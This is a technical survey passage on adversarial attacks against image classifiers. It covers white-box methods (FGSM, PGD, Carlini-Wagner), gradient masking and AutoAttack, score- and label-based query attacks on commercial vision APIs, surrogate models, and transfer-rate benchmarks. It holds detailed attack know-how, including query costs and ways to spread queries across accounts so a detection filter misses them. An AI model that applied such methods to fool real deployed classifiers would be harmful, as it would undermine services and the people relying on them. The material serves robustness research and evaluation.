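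Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but allows α to be larger than ε/T. This matters when the gradient changes sign, because with steps of exactly ε/T, a colour value reaches the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction every time. Wu and colleagues run PGD for ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255, so a colour value can reach the edge in eight steps and have two left to turn back. If a step would take the value past the edge, PGD clips it to the edge, which is the "projection" in the name. PGD attackers also commonly start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from several such points, keeping any successful result.

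The toy cat photograph shows why several small steps can work better than one large one. Its logits are 4 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 1 for "dog". Suppose that raising a group of colour values by u 8-bit steps changes the "fox" logit by u − 0.1u² and does not change the other two. The slope is positive at the original image, so FGSM with a budget of 16/255 raises the group by 16 steps. The "fox" logit falls by 9.6, and the label stays "cat". I-FGSM moves up 1.6 steps at a time. Its fourth move takes it past the peak at u = 5, where the slope turns negative, so it then alternates between 4.8 and 6.4. It finishes at 6.4, where the "fox" logit is about 4.3 and the label is "fox". FGSM would have succeeded with a budget of 4/255, so a larger budget can make a one-step attack fail.

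A real image has 150,528 colour values, and the best direction to change one depends on the values of the others. Recomputing the gradient also accounts for this.

### White-box success rates on ResNets

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, at a budget of 16/255, FGSM had an untargeted success rate of 49.2% on the ResNet-50, compared with 99.6% for I-FGSM, which takes ten steps. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would already produce the best possible perturbation, and more steps could not improve on it. The linear approximation is therefore badly wrong at this budget for about half of the images. The same FGSM images fooled the older VGG-16 slightly more often, at 54.6%, which suggests that a single step this long makes little use of what is specific to the ResNet-50.

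Success rates near 100% also make it impossible to compare stronger attacks. Several refinements of I-FGSM in the same benchmark score between 99% and 100% on the ResNet-50. At a quarter of this budget, Athalye and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% on an ImageNet classifier with a cleaning network in front of it, so an ordinary classifier may have no accuracy left at that budget either.

At that smaller budget, adversarially trained models are more informative. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two Wide ResNet-50s, versions of ResNet-50 with more channels, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at 4/255. One labelled 70.5% of the unchanged images correctly, 43.7% after PGD with 100 steps, and 40.0% after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The other scored 69.6%, 48.4% and 42.4%. AutoAttack fooled the two models on about 43% and 39% of the images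 they had labelled correctly. PGD is a good attack, but even with 100 steps it missed adversarial examples for about 4% and 6% of all images, so its results overstated these models' robustness.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and try to raise the loss within it. Another approach, going back to the 2013 paper, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the untargeted problem as

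minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with x + δ a valid image

No formula gives the answer directly. A gradient cannot work with the condition as it stands either, because a label changes abruptly and gives no indication of how close the image is to the change. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty that varies smoothly with the logits z. For a target label t and the L2 norm, their attack solves

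minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max(largest zᵢ with i ≠ t, minus zₜ, −κ)

If "fox" is the target in the toy example, the largest other logit is 4 and the "fox" logit is 2, so the penalty g is 2. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, the penalty then stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the loss further only by making δ smaller. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until "fox" leads by 5, which gives a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation.

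The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if it is too large, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the optimisation, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keep the smallest perturbation that worked. To keep colour values between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w.

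This takes far more computation than I-FGSM, but it gives a distance for each image, and an evaluator can use those distances to calculate an upper bound on the model's accuracy at every budget. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 1/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 9/255, accuracy is at most 75% at a budget of 2/255 and at most 25% at 8/255. Awad and colleagues measured accuracy at only five budgets, running 20-step PGD at each. As the budget increased, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 fell from 61.5% on unchanged images to 46.3%, 32.0%, 21.1%, 13.4% and 8.4%.

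### When the gradient misleads

All these attacks can fail against a model whose gradients are masked. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 gives 400, 200 and 100. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any image, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "cat" now differs from 1 by about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed cross-entropy loss and its gradient are both exactly 0. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, which is also 0, so they leave the image unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy under these attacks would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

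This is the simplest form of masking. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trained networks to give very confident outputs, had a similar effect. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use differences between logits, succeeded every time. Rounding can also weaken an attack when the gradient is merely small. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes earlier work that identified relative errors in the gradient, made worse by floating-point arithmetic, as a basic cause of overestimated robustness.

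Defences can mask gradients in other ways. Some apply a discontinuous transformation to the image, as thermometer encoding does. Others add randomness, so that the gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. A defence may also make the loss so jagged that the gradient at a point describes the loss only very close to that point. Designers may mask gradients unintentionally and believe that their model has become robust.

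The clearest sign of gradient masking, as with thermometer encoding, is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this in a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. One compression model, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used gradients through the defence but failed against black-box attacks. It also failed when the attacker trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradients. For a different compression model, the true gradients gave the best or nearly the best attack, as expected without masking, though the imitation sometimes did better at 16/255.

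An attack with an unlimited budget is another check for gradient masking. If the attacker may change every colour value by up to 255/255, they can replace the image entirely, and accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, ran this check on a small ResNet, ResNet-20. Accuracy was still 16% after an iterated attack with momentum, and all the iterated attacks that used cross-entropy showed signs of masking. The study also warns against treating several iterated white-box attacks as independent evidence. PGD and its relatives follow the same gradient, so they tend to fail together.

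*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists further checks for obfuscated gradients. Iterated attacks should beat single-step ones, a larger budget should not lower an iterated attack's success rate, and random sampling within the budget should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. A defence can pass all these checks and still have weak gradients, so passing them does not prove robustness.

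### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If one step has no useful derivative, the attacker can use the real step in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, as with the imitation network in *Keep It Real*. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. If the loss is flat, the attacker can use a different loss function.

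*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives an example on ImageNet, where the defence picks one of two ResNet-18s at random for each image. The paper shows three images for which, within a budget of 4/255, a strong standard version of PGD fooled neither network but an attack designed for random ensembles fooled both. Three selected images are not enough to estimate a success rate, but they prove that the standard attack missed adversarial examples within the budget.

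Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two evaluators may design different ones. AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, is the usual standardised alternative. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, they are:

- Auto-PGD (APGD), untargeted, with the cross-entropy loss
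- a targeted Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio
- a targeted version of Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for small perturbations
- Square Attack, a score-based black-box attack

Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, checks progress at set points, and halves the step when the loss has stopped improving, restarting from the best image so far. The second loss deals with the scaling problem described above. In its untargeted form it is

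−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the toy photograph, this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the value stays the same and its gradient remains useful. Square Attack covers cases where no gradient helps.

AutoAttack's inventors ran it on more than fifty published models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Standardisation also helps avoid programming errors. *AttackBench* (2024) compared over 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few consistently did well. Implementation errors prevented many from finding better perturbations or from running at all.

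Scionis and colleagues criticise the reliance on AutoAttack because it tests one perturbation budget at a time, doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case, and provides no way to trade computation against accuracy. They combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation and compared the set with AutoAttack on thirteen models they had not used to choose the attacks. With up to 12,000 passes through the model per image, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the thirteen models under the L-infinity norm and on twelve under L2.

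But the margins under L-infinity were small. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on these models, where 100% means matching the best attack in the pool on every image. Almost all of the models used some form of adversarial training and have fairly well-behaved gradients. AutoAttack is a good test for such models, but its results on them are weak evidence of how well it would test a defence that works differently. RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, therefore generally accepts only defences that have nonzero gradients and use no randomness, and it welcomes adaptive attacks on any listed model.

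### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

AutoAttack and an adaptive attack can give very different estimates of a defence's robustness, as they did for one built on a ResNet-152. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported robustness comparable to the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

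The defence has two parts. The first turns each 32 by 32 image into four versions with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, varies the contrast and colour slightly, and resizes all four to 32 by 32. The network receives the stack as a single image with twelve channels instead of three.

The second part uses predictions from many intermediate layers as well as the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers still mostly represent a dog. They combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value any predictor gives that class from every predictor's value for it. The class's final score is the median of the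 resulting values, or the value at a fixed rank, such as the third highest.

Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "fox" the logits (4, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 50), and the last predictor is under attack. Averaging gives "cat" 2.7 and "fox" 18.3, so the label is "fox". CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−50, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "fox", so the label is "cat". An attacker can no longer change the label just by pushing one predictor to an extreme.

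Taking the median also makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. The gradient passes only through the predictor that currently holds the middle value, so it gives no information about the others. When a step moves that predictor, another may take its place, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this switching as an advantage, a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. It is also likely to cause gradient masking. Yu, Gao and Xu had already found in *MORA* that leading attacks overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences.

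Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found signs of gradient masking and designed adaptive attacks. Among other changes, they replaced the loss with one based on Carlini and Wagner's penalty. The results below all use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the re-evaluation's figures come from its corrected version.

| Evaluation | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
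|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original paper | about 72% | about 48% |
| AutoAttack, re-evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attack, re-evaluation | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The re-evaluation used 100 test images, so the adaptive results have a standard error of about three percentage points. Sampling error of that size is far too small to explain a fall of 34 points on CIFAR-100 or 51 on CIFAR-10.

A test of CrossMax alone points to the same cause. In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan trained ten separate models and combined them both by CrossMax and as a standard ensemble. When PGD attacked the CrossMax ensemble directly, its accuracy was 77.8%. The standard ensemble scored 78.4% on the same images, so PGD had found few perturbations that harmed either one. But images made by attacking the standard ensemble reduced the CrossMax ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. Both ensembles used the same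 model weights, so only the rule for combining them had hidden the adversarial examples. Jordan notes that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported only about 17% accuracy for this kind of ensemble, probably because they used a stronger attack. The test did not include the multi-resolution input or the ResNet-152.

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the attack's repeated rounds of PGD. The code kept each round's output within 8/255 of that round's starting image, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and twenty rounds could take it to 160/255. Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr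 acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Measuring the distance ‖x′ − x‖ between each finished image x′ and the original photograph x would have caught it.

Fort also ran his own adaptive attack within the correct budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He used a model with predictions from all 54 layers, which he describes as significantly stronger than the demonstration version that Zhang and colleagues attacked, so both his figure and theirs can be right. Fort's note appears to be the latest publication in the exchange. By his own figure, the defence's accuracy under attack may be less than half of the 48% measured with AutoAttack.

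Fort's second objection concerns the perturbation budget. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images, one of a house that the model now labelled "road" and one of the sea that it labelled "mountain". When asked to choose from a short list of classes, most of the audience picked the model's label. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in a 32 by 32 image, some of the images counted as successful attacks are not adversarial examples. Two hand-picked images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens. Correcting the accuracy figures would require a controlled test with many images and unrestricted labels.

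## How a black-box attacker learns from queries

A black-box attacker cannot run backpropagation through the target model, but can send it images and see how its output changes. If the output includes scores, the attacker can use these changes to estimate the slope of the loss.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct method is finite differences, which measures the slope for one colour value at a time. The attacker raises the value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

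gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a perturbation that changes colour value i by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that for the toy cat photograph, raising one value by h moves the "fox" logit from 2 to 2.1, and lowering it by h moves the logit to 1.9. The losses are 0.182 and 0.159 respectively, so the attacker should raise this value. Each value takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps of I-FGSM would take about three million.

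Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the colour values at once. They draw random noise u, query x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and compare the probabilities P of the class they want. If P is higher at x + σu, then u points at least slightly uphill. Averaging over k such pairs gives the estimate

g ≈ (1 / 2kσ) × Σ (P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)) · uⱼ

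When k is much smaller than the number of colour values n, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/n). With k = 25 pairs and n = 150,528, the cosine is 0.013, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. It is still more useful than a random direction, which has a typical cosine of only 0.003 and points downhill half the time. The attacker makes progress by taking many of these inaccurate steps.

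Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted form of PGD against Inception v3, using gradient estimates that each came from 50 random points. At a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Computing a single gradient by finite differences would take 536,406 queries on that network, which takes larger images than a ResNet.

### Random search

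An attacker who can see the model's scores can also attack without estimating the gradient. In random search, the attacker makes a random change to the image, keeps it if the loss falls, and otherwise undoes it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this old method and is now the black-box attack in AutoAttack. Its loss is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, so the attack succeeds when the loss drops below zero.

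The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full ε at random. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the target model, and keep the change if the loss has fallen.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller. Throughout the attack, every colour value differs from the original by the full budget, except where clipping reduces the difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie at this limit.

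Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter covers a small square patch, and a square perturbation completely fills more of these patches than another shape of the same area. On a ResNet-50, scattering the same number of changed pixels at random raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 339. Starting from a random perturbation instead of stripes raised the median number of queries from 11 to 26.

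With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the attack fooled the ResNet-50 on every correctly classified image in a sample of 1,000 at a perturbation budget of 0.05, which is large enough to be visible. At 4/255, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible, it succeeded on 99.7% of images with a median of 213 queries. That is less than a thousandth of the queries needed to estimate one gradient by finite differences.

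Query averages can mislead because they usually count only the successful attacks. Under an L2 budget of 5, the SimBA-DCT attack averaged 582 queries against the ResNet-50, compared with 616 for Square Attack. But SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images, while Square Attack failed on 0.7%. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 563.

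Targeted attacks need far more queries. Against Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, Square Attack produced a randomly chosen label for every image, but it used 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 for untargeted attacks. Under the L2 limit, it failed to produce the chosen label for 33.5% of images even with 60,000 queries.

Random search can also work where the local gradient is misleading, because it tries large changes. On an adversarially trained digit classifier with masked gradients, PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.5, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

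### Attacks that use only the label

Small changes to the cat photograph rarely alter its top label, so the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an image that the target model already labels as something else. An untargeted attack can start with random noise, and a targeted attack starts with a photograph of the target class. The attacker then moves towards the original along the decision boundary, the surface where the top label changes.

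In each iteration, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the label reverts to "cat", the attacker discards the step. The attacker adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, as they would if the boundary were flat at that scale.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. Their median squared L2 size was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack with default settings, and a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient attack. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Brendel and colleagues note that most of the queries shrink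 a perturbation that is already hard to see. In a targeted example, people could clearly recognise the original cat after around 10,000 queries, while the network still classified the image as a dalmatian.

Much of this cost comes from discarding steps that fail. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. They first find a point x very near the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between an image with the wrong label and the original. At such a point, the toy model's "cat" and "fox" logits are nearly equal, so even a tiny change can flip the label. They add small random perturbations δu, record φ = +1 when the label is wrong and φ = −1 when it is right, and average:

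direction ≈ average of φ(x + δu) · u

This estimates the gradient's direction from labels alone, but only near the boundary, because elsewhere φ has the same value for every u. The attacker moves along the estimated direction, halving the step until the classifier mislabels the image, and then returns to the boundary by another binary search. The first estimate uses 100 random perturbations, and later ones use more.

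The table compares untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. The Square Attack results are from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The others are from Chen and colleagues, who tested 100 images and reported the median perturbation size after a fixed number of queries. This means each attack found an adversarial example within the size shown for half of the images.

| Attack | Output used | Norm and budget | Images fooled | Queries |
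|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores | L-infinity, 12.75/255 | 100% | median 11, mean 73 |
| Square Attack | scores | L-infinity, 4/255 | 99.7% | median 213, mean 652 |
| Square Attack | scores | L2, 5 | 99.3% | median 170, mean 616 |
| HopSkipJump | label | L-infinity, 14.5/255 | 50% | 1,000 |
| HopSkipJump | label | L-infinity, 4.3/255 | 50% | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | label | L-infinity, 1.8/255 | 50% | 20,000 |
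| HopSkipJump | label | L2, 2.3 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Boundary Attack | label | L2, 32 | 50% | 5,000 |

At a perturbation budget near 4/255, HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, needed about 5,000 queries to get half of the images misclassified. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed about 213. The samples differ, so the ratio is rough, but an attacker with access to scores clearly needs far fewer queries. Targeted label-only attacks are harder still. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity perturbation for a chosen label was 0.091, or about 23/255.

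These figures date from 2019, and later work has tried to eliminate the remaining wasted queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by comparing two directions without finding exactly where either one crosses the boundary. It tries both at the same distance from the original, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

All these attacks have to repeat their queries for every new image. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* instead uses queries to train a surrogate model, which the attacker can then reuse for any number of images.

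The attacker collects a few images, asks the target model to label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. To get more training data, they move each image x a short way in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the label the target gave:

x_new = x + λ · sign(gradient of that score)

The target model labels the new images, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. This concentrates queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest. Surrogates trained on random noise labeled by the target failed to learn.

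The researchers first tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on images they uploaded and hid the classifier's design and weights. They began with 150 digits from the MNIST test set, ran six rounds, and made FGSM examples on the surrogate. At a budget of 0.3, the MetaMind model mislabelled 84.24% of them. It mislabelled 78.72% of the examples from another surrogate, which began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 labels. That surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the target model. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google had success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

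The researchers had created each target model through their own account. The tests therefore show that hiding the weights did not protect these models, but not that the method works on a large classifier trained on a company's private photographs. The perturbation budget of 0.3, or 76.5/255, was also far larger than those used for ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues objected that the method worked where images within a class look alike, as digits do, and that nobody had yet shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

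The number of images to label doubles with each round, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* slows this growth by creating new images from only a random sample of the existing ones in later rounds. For example, if the set doubles for three rounds, to 800 images, and then grows by 400 in each of the next three, the total is 2,000.

### Guiding queries with a surrogate

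A surrogate's gradient can also save queries even when it is too inaccurate for reliable transfer. By the cosine formula above, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's is as good as a random-direction estimate from about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 queries. The Biased Boundary Attack, for example, partly bases its random steps on a surrogate's gradient. According to Chen and colleagues, this greatly reduces the number of queries but makes the attack depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

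BASES, a more recent attack, combines several surrogates and uses the target model's outputs to adjust the weight of each one. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches over ten weights instead of 150,528 colour values. This search needs fewer queries, but it can only find perturbations that some mixture of the surrogates produces. Djilani and colleagues report that BASES fooled the most robust ImageNet models only 1.26% of the time, and 12.55% of the time when the attacker used robust surrogates.

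Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the query savings don't account for the computation needed to train surrogate models, which is high for ImageNet. This objection is weaker when the attacker can download trained surrogates.

### What limits query attacks in practice

Query fees do little to deter the most efficient attacks. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers after the first 2,500. At that price, 213 queries would cost about 50 cents and 5,000 would cost $12, but the 1.2 million queries the Boundary Attack needs for a single image would cost about $2,900.

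Rate limits have a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, so an attacker could make 5,000 queries in under three minutes and 1.2 million in about eleven hours. A much lower limit could stop label-only attacks, but it would also restrict customers who process many photographs.

A service could also try to detect the attack by treating many similar queries in a short time as fraud, as Chen and colleagues suggest, though they did not test such a filter. Query attacks leave an obvious pattern. In a Square Attack with a budget of 4/255, no two queries differ by more than 8/255 in any colour value, whereas ordinary customers seldom send hundreds of near-copies of one photograph. A filter that compares only recent queries from one account would be easy to evade, however, because an attacker could spread the queries over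 several accounts or a longer period. It would also miss an attacker who builds the image on a surrogate and sends it once.

Hiding the scores makes an attack take more queries, but it can still succeed. In the targeted attacks on Inception v3, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 with all scores to 49,624 with only the top class and its probability. With only the top label, it rose to 2.7 million, and the success rate was still 90%. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for a varying list of labels. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, they made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. Brendel and colleagues ignored the scores when they attacked Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers. They found adversarial examples, but most needed larger perturbations than on ImageNet models, and some had slightly noticeable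 noise.

Rounding the scores should most hinder gradient estimates, which rely on small differences between scores. If a service rounds probabilities to one decimal place, a fall from 0.844 to 0.834 disappears. Random search makes larger changes to the image, so some of the resulting score changes may still show after rounding. Rounding cannot make the attack harder than returning only the top label would, because the attacker still sees that label.

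Djilani and colleagues describe other defences that change the image or the scores. One adds random noise to each query to disrupt gradient estimates, and another alters the logits to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction. Altering the logits does little against HopSkipJump if the labels stay the same. They also cite work in which preprocessing, such as resizing an image before classification, made attacks not designed for it up to seven times less effective. Attacks that took the preprocessing into account easily overcame it.

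## Measuring how often adversarial examples transfer

An attacker who builds an image on a surrogate and submits it only once gets no feedback from the target model, so everything depends on how likely the image is to transfer. That likelihood varies with the attack A, the surrogate s, the target model t and the perturbation budget ε, so a transfer rate only has meaning for a particular combination of the four:

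transferability(A, s, t, ε) = (images built with A on s, within ε, that t mislabels) / (images built with A on s, within ε)

Changing any of the four can shift the transfer rate by tens of percentage points. Swapping the surrogate and target models usually changes it too.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Early measurements of transfer used small networks and small images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured transfer between five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, VGG-16, and GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that applies filters of several sizes side by side. They downloaded trained weights for each model and randomly chose 100 validation images that all five labelled correctly.

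They built 100 untargeted adversarial examples against each model by running a standard optimiser for 100 steps, then tested these images on all five models. The table shows the percentage of images that each model still labelled correctly, so a low number means many examples transferred.

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
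| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Each row is a surrogate model and each column is a target model. The diagonal contains the white-box results, where every attack succeeded. ResNet-101 had 13% accuracy on the 100 images built on ResNet-152, so 87 transferred. VGG-16 had 19% accuracy on the same images.

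An attacker cannot use the transfer rate in one direction between two models to infer the rate in the other. GoogLeNet correctly labelled 11% of the adversarial images made against ResNet-152, but ResNet-152 correctly labelled 39% of those made against GoogLeNet. Of the five models, GoogLeNet was the worst surrogate and the easiest target.

A shared architecture gave the attacker no clear advantage. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 17% of the adversarial images built on VGG-16, 18% of those built on ResNet-152 and 21% of those built on ResNet-101. With 100 images, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the three surrogates. Averaged over all pairs, the other ResNets correctly labelled 19% of the images built on one ResNet, and the two non-ResNet networks correctly labelled 17%.

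Many of the transferred examples only just succeeded. ResNet-101 ranked the true label first for 13% of the ResNet-152 images and in its top five for 43%. So out of every 100 images, 87 transferred, but a service that lists five labels would still have included the right one for 30 of those 87.

### The size of the perturbation

Liu and colleagues measured perturbations by their root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The average RMSD in the matrix above was about 23. A perturbation that large cannot fit within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, because a perturbation's RMSD can never exceed its largest single change. Its L2 length is about 35, seven times the L2 budget of 5 in the Square Attack tests on ResNet-50.

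They controlled the size of the perturbations through the optimiser's step length, and repeated the experiment with much shorter steps. The next table compares the two sets of images built on ResNet-152 with images that had only random noise added.

| Change to the image | Average RMSD | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation from ResNet-152 | 1.25 | 0% | 86% | 87% | 93% | 96% |
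| Large perturbation from ResNet-152 | 22.83 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| Random noise | 23.59 | 83% | 86% | 78% | 74% | 67% |

The small perturbations fooled ResNet-152 every time but rarely transferred, as in the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits.

Noise alone, which serves as a baseline, made GoogLeNet mislabel a third of the images, so part of its high error rate on transferred examples reflects a weakness to any large change. Noise affected the ResNets less. ResNet-101 mislabelled about 14% of the noisy images but 87% of the adversarial images built on ResNet-152, so most of its errors on the adversarial images come from the direction of the perturbation.

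Architecture seems to matter more when the perturbations are small. An average of 11.5% of the small perturbations transferred over the six pairs of different ResNets, compared with 4.7% from the ResNets to VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These are averages of small counts on the same 100 photographs, so the difference is suggestive at best. But it would make sense if large perturbations fooled almost any network, while small ones fooled only networks with architectures similar to the surrogate's.

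Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest transferable perturbation along a fixed direction. They computed the gradient of VGG-16 once for each image, moved the image along it in short steps, and noted when both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gave a wrong label. Both models eventually mislabelled every image, but the most resistant image needed an RMSD of about 81, nearly a third of the colour range. A person may no longer see the original content in an image changed that much, and it would then not count as an adversarial example.

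The average transfer rate rises with the perturbation budget, but a larger perturbation can fail on an individual image where a smaller one succeeded. For one photograph, ResNet-152's label changed from right to wrong and back several times as the perturbation grew, so four separate ranges of perturbation size fooled it.

### A benchmark from 2026

The study of five classifiers predates vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute the features of each patch from all the others. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four vision transformers, four convolutional networks and five defences. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, resized from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. Each image has a true label and a chosen wrong label for targeted attacks.

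The table shows the untargeted attack success rates of FGSM and I-FGSM, with examples built on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255. A higher rate means that more images fooled the model.

| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% |
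| PiT (transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| HGD (removes noise first) | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Randomised smoothing (votes over noisy copies) | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NRP (purifies the image with a network) | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| DiffPure (purifies it with a diffusion model) | 15.8% | 8.7% |

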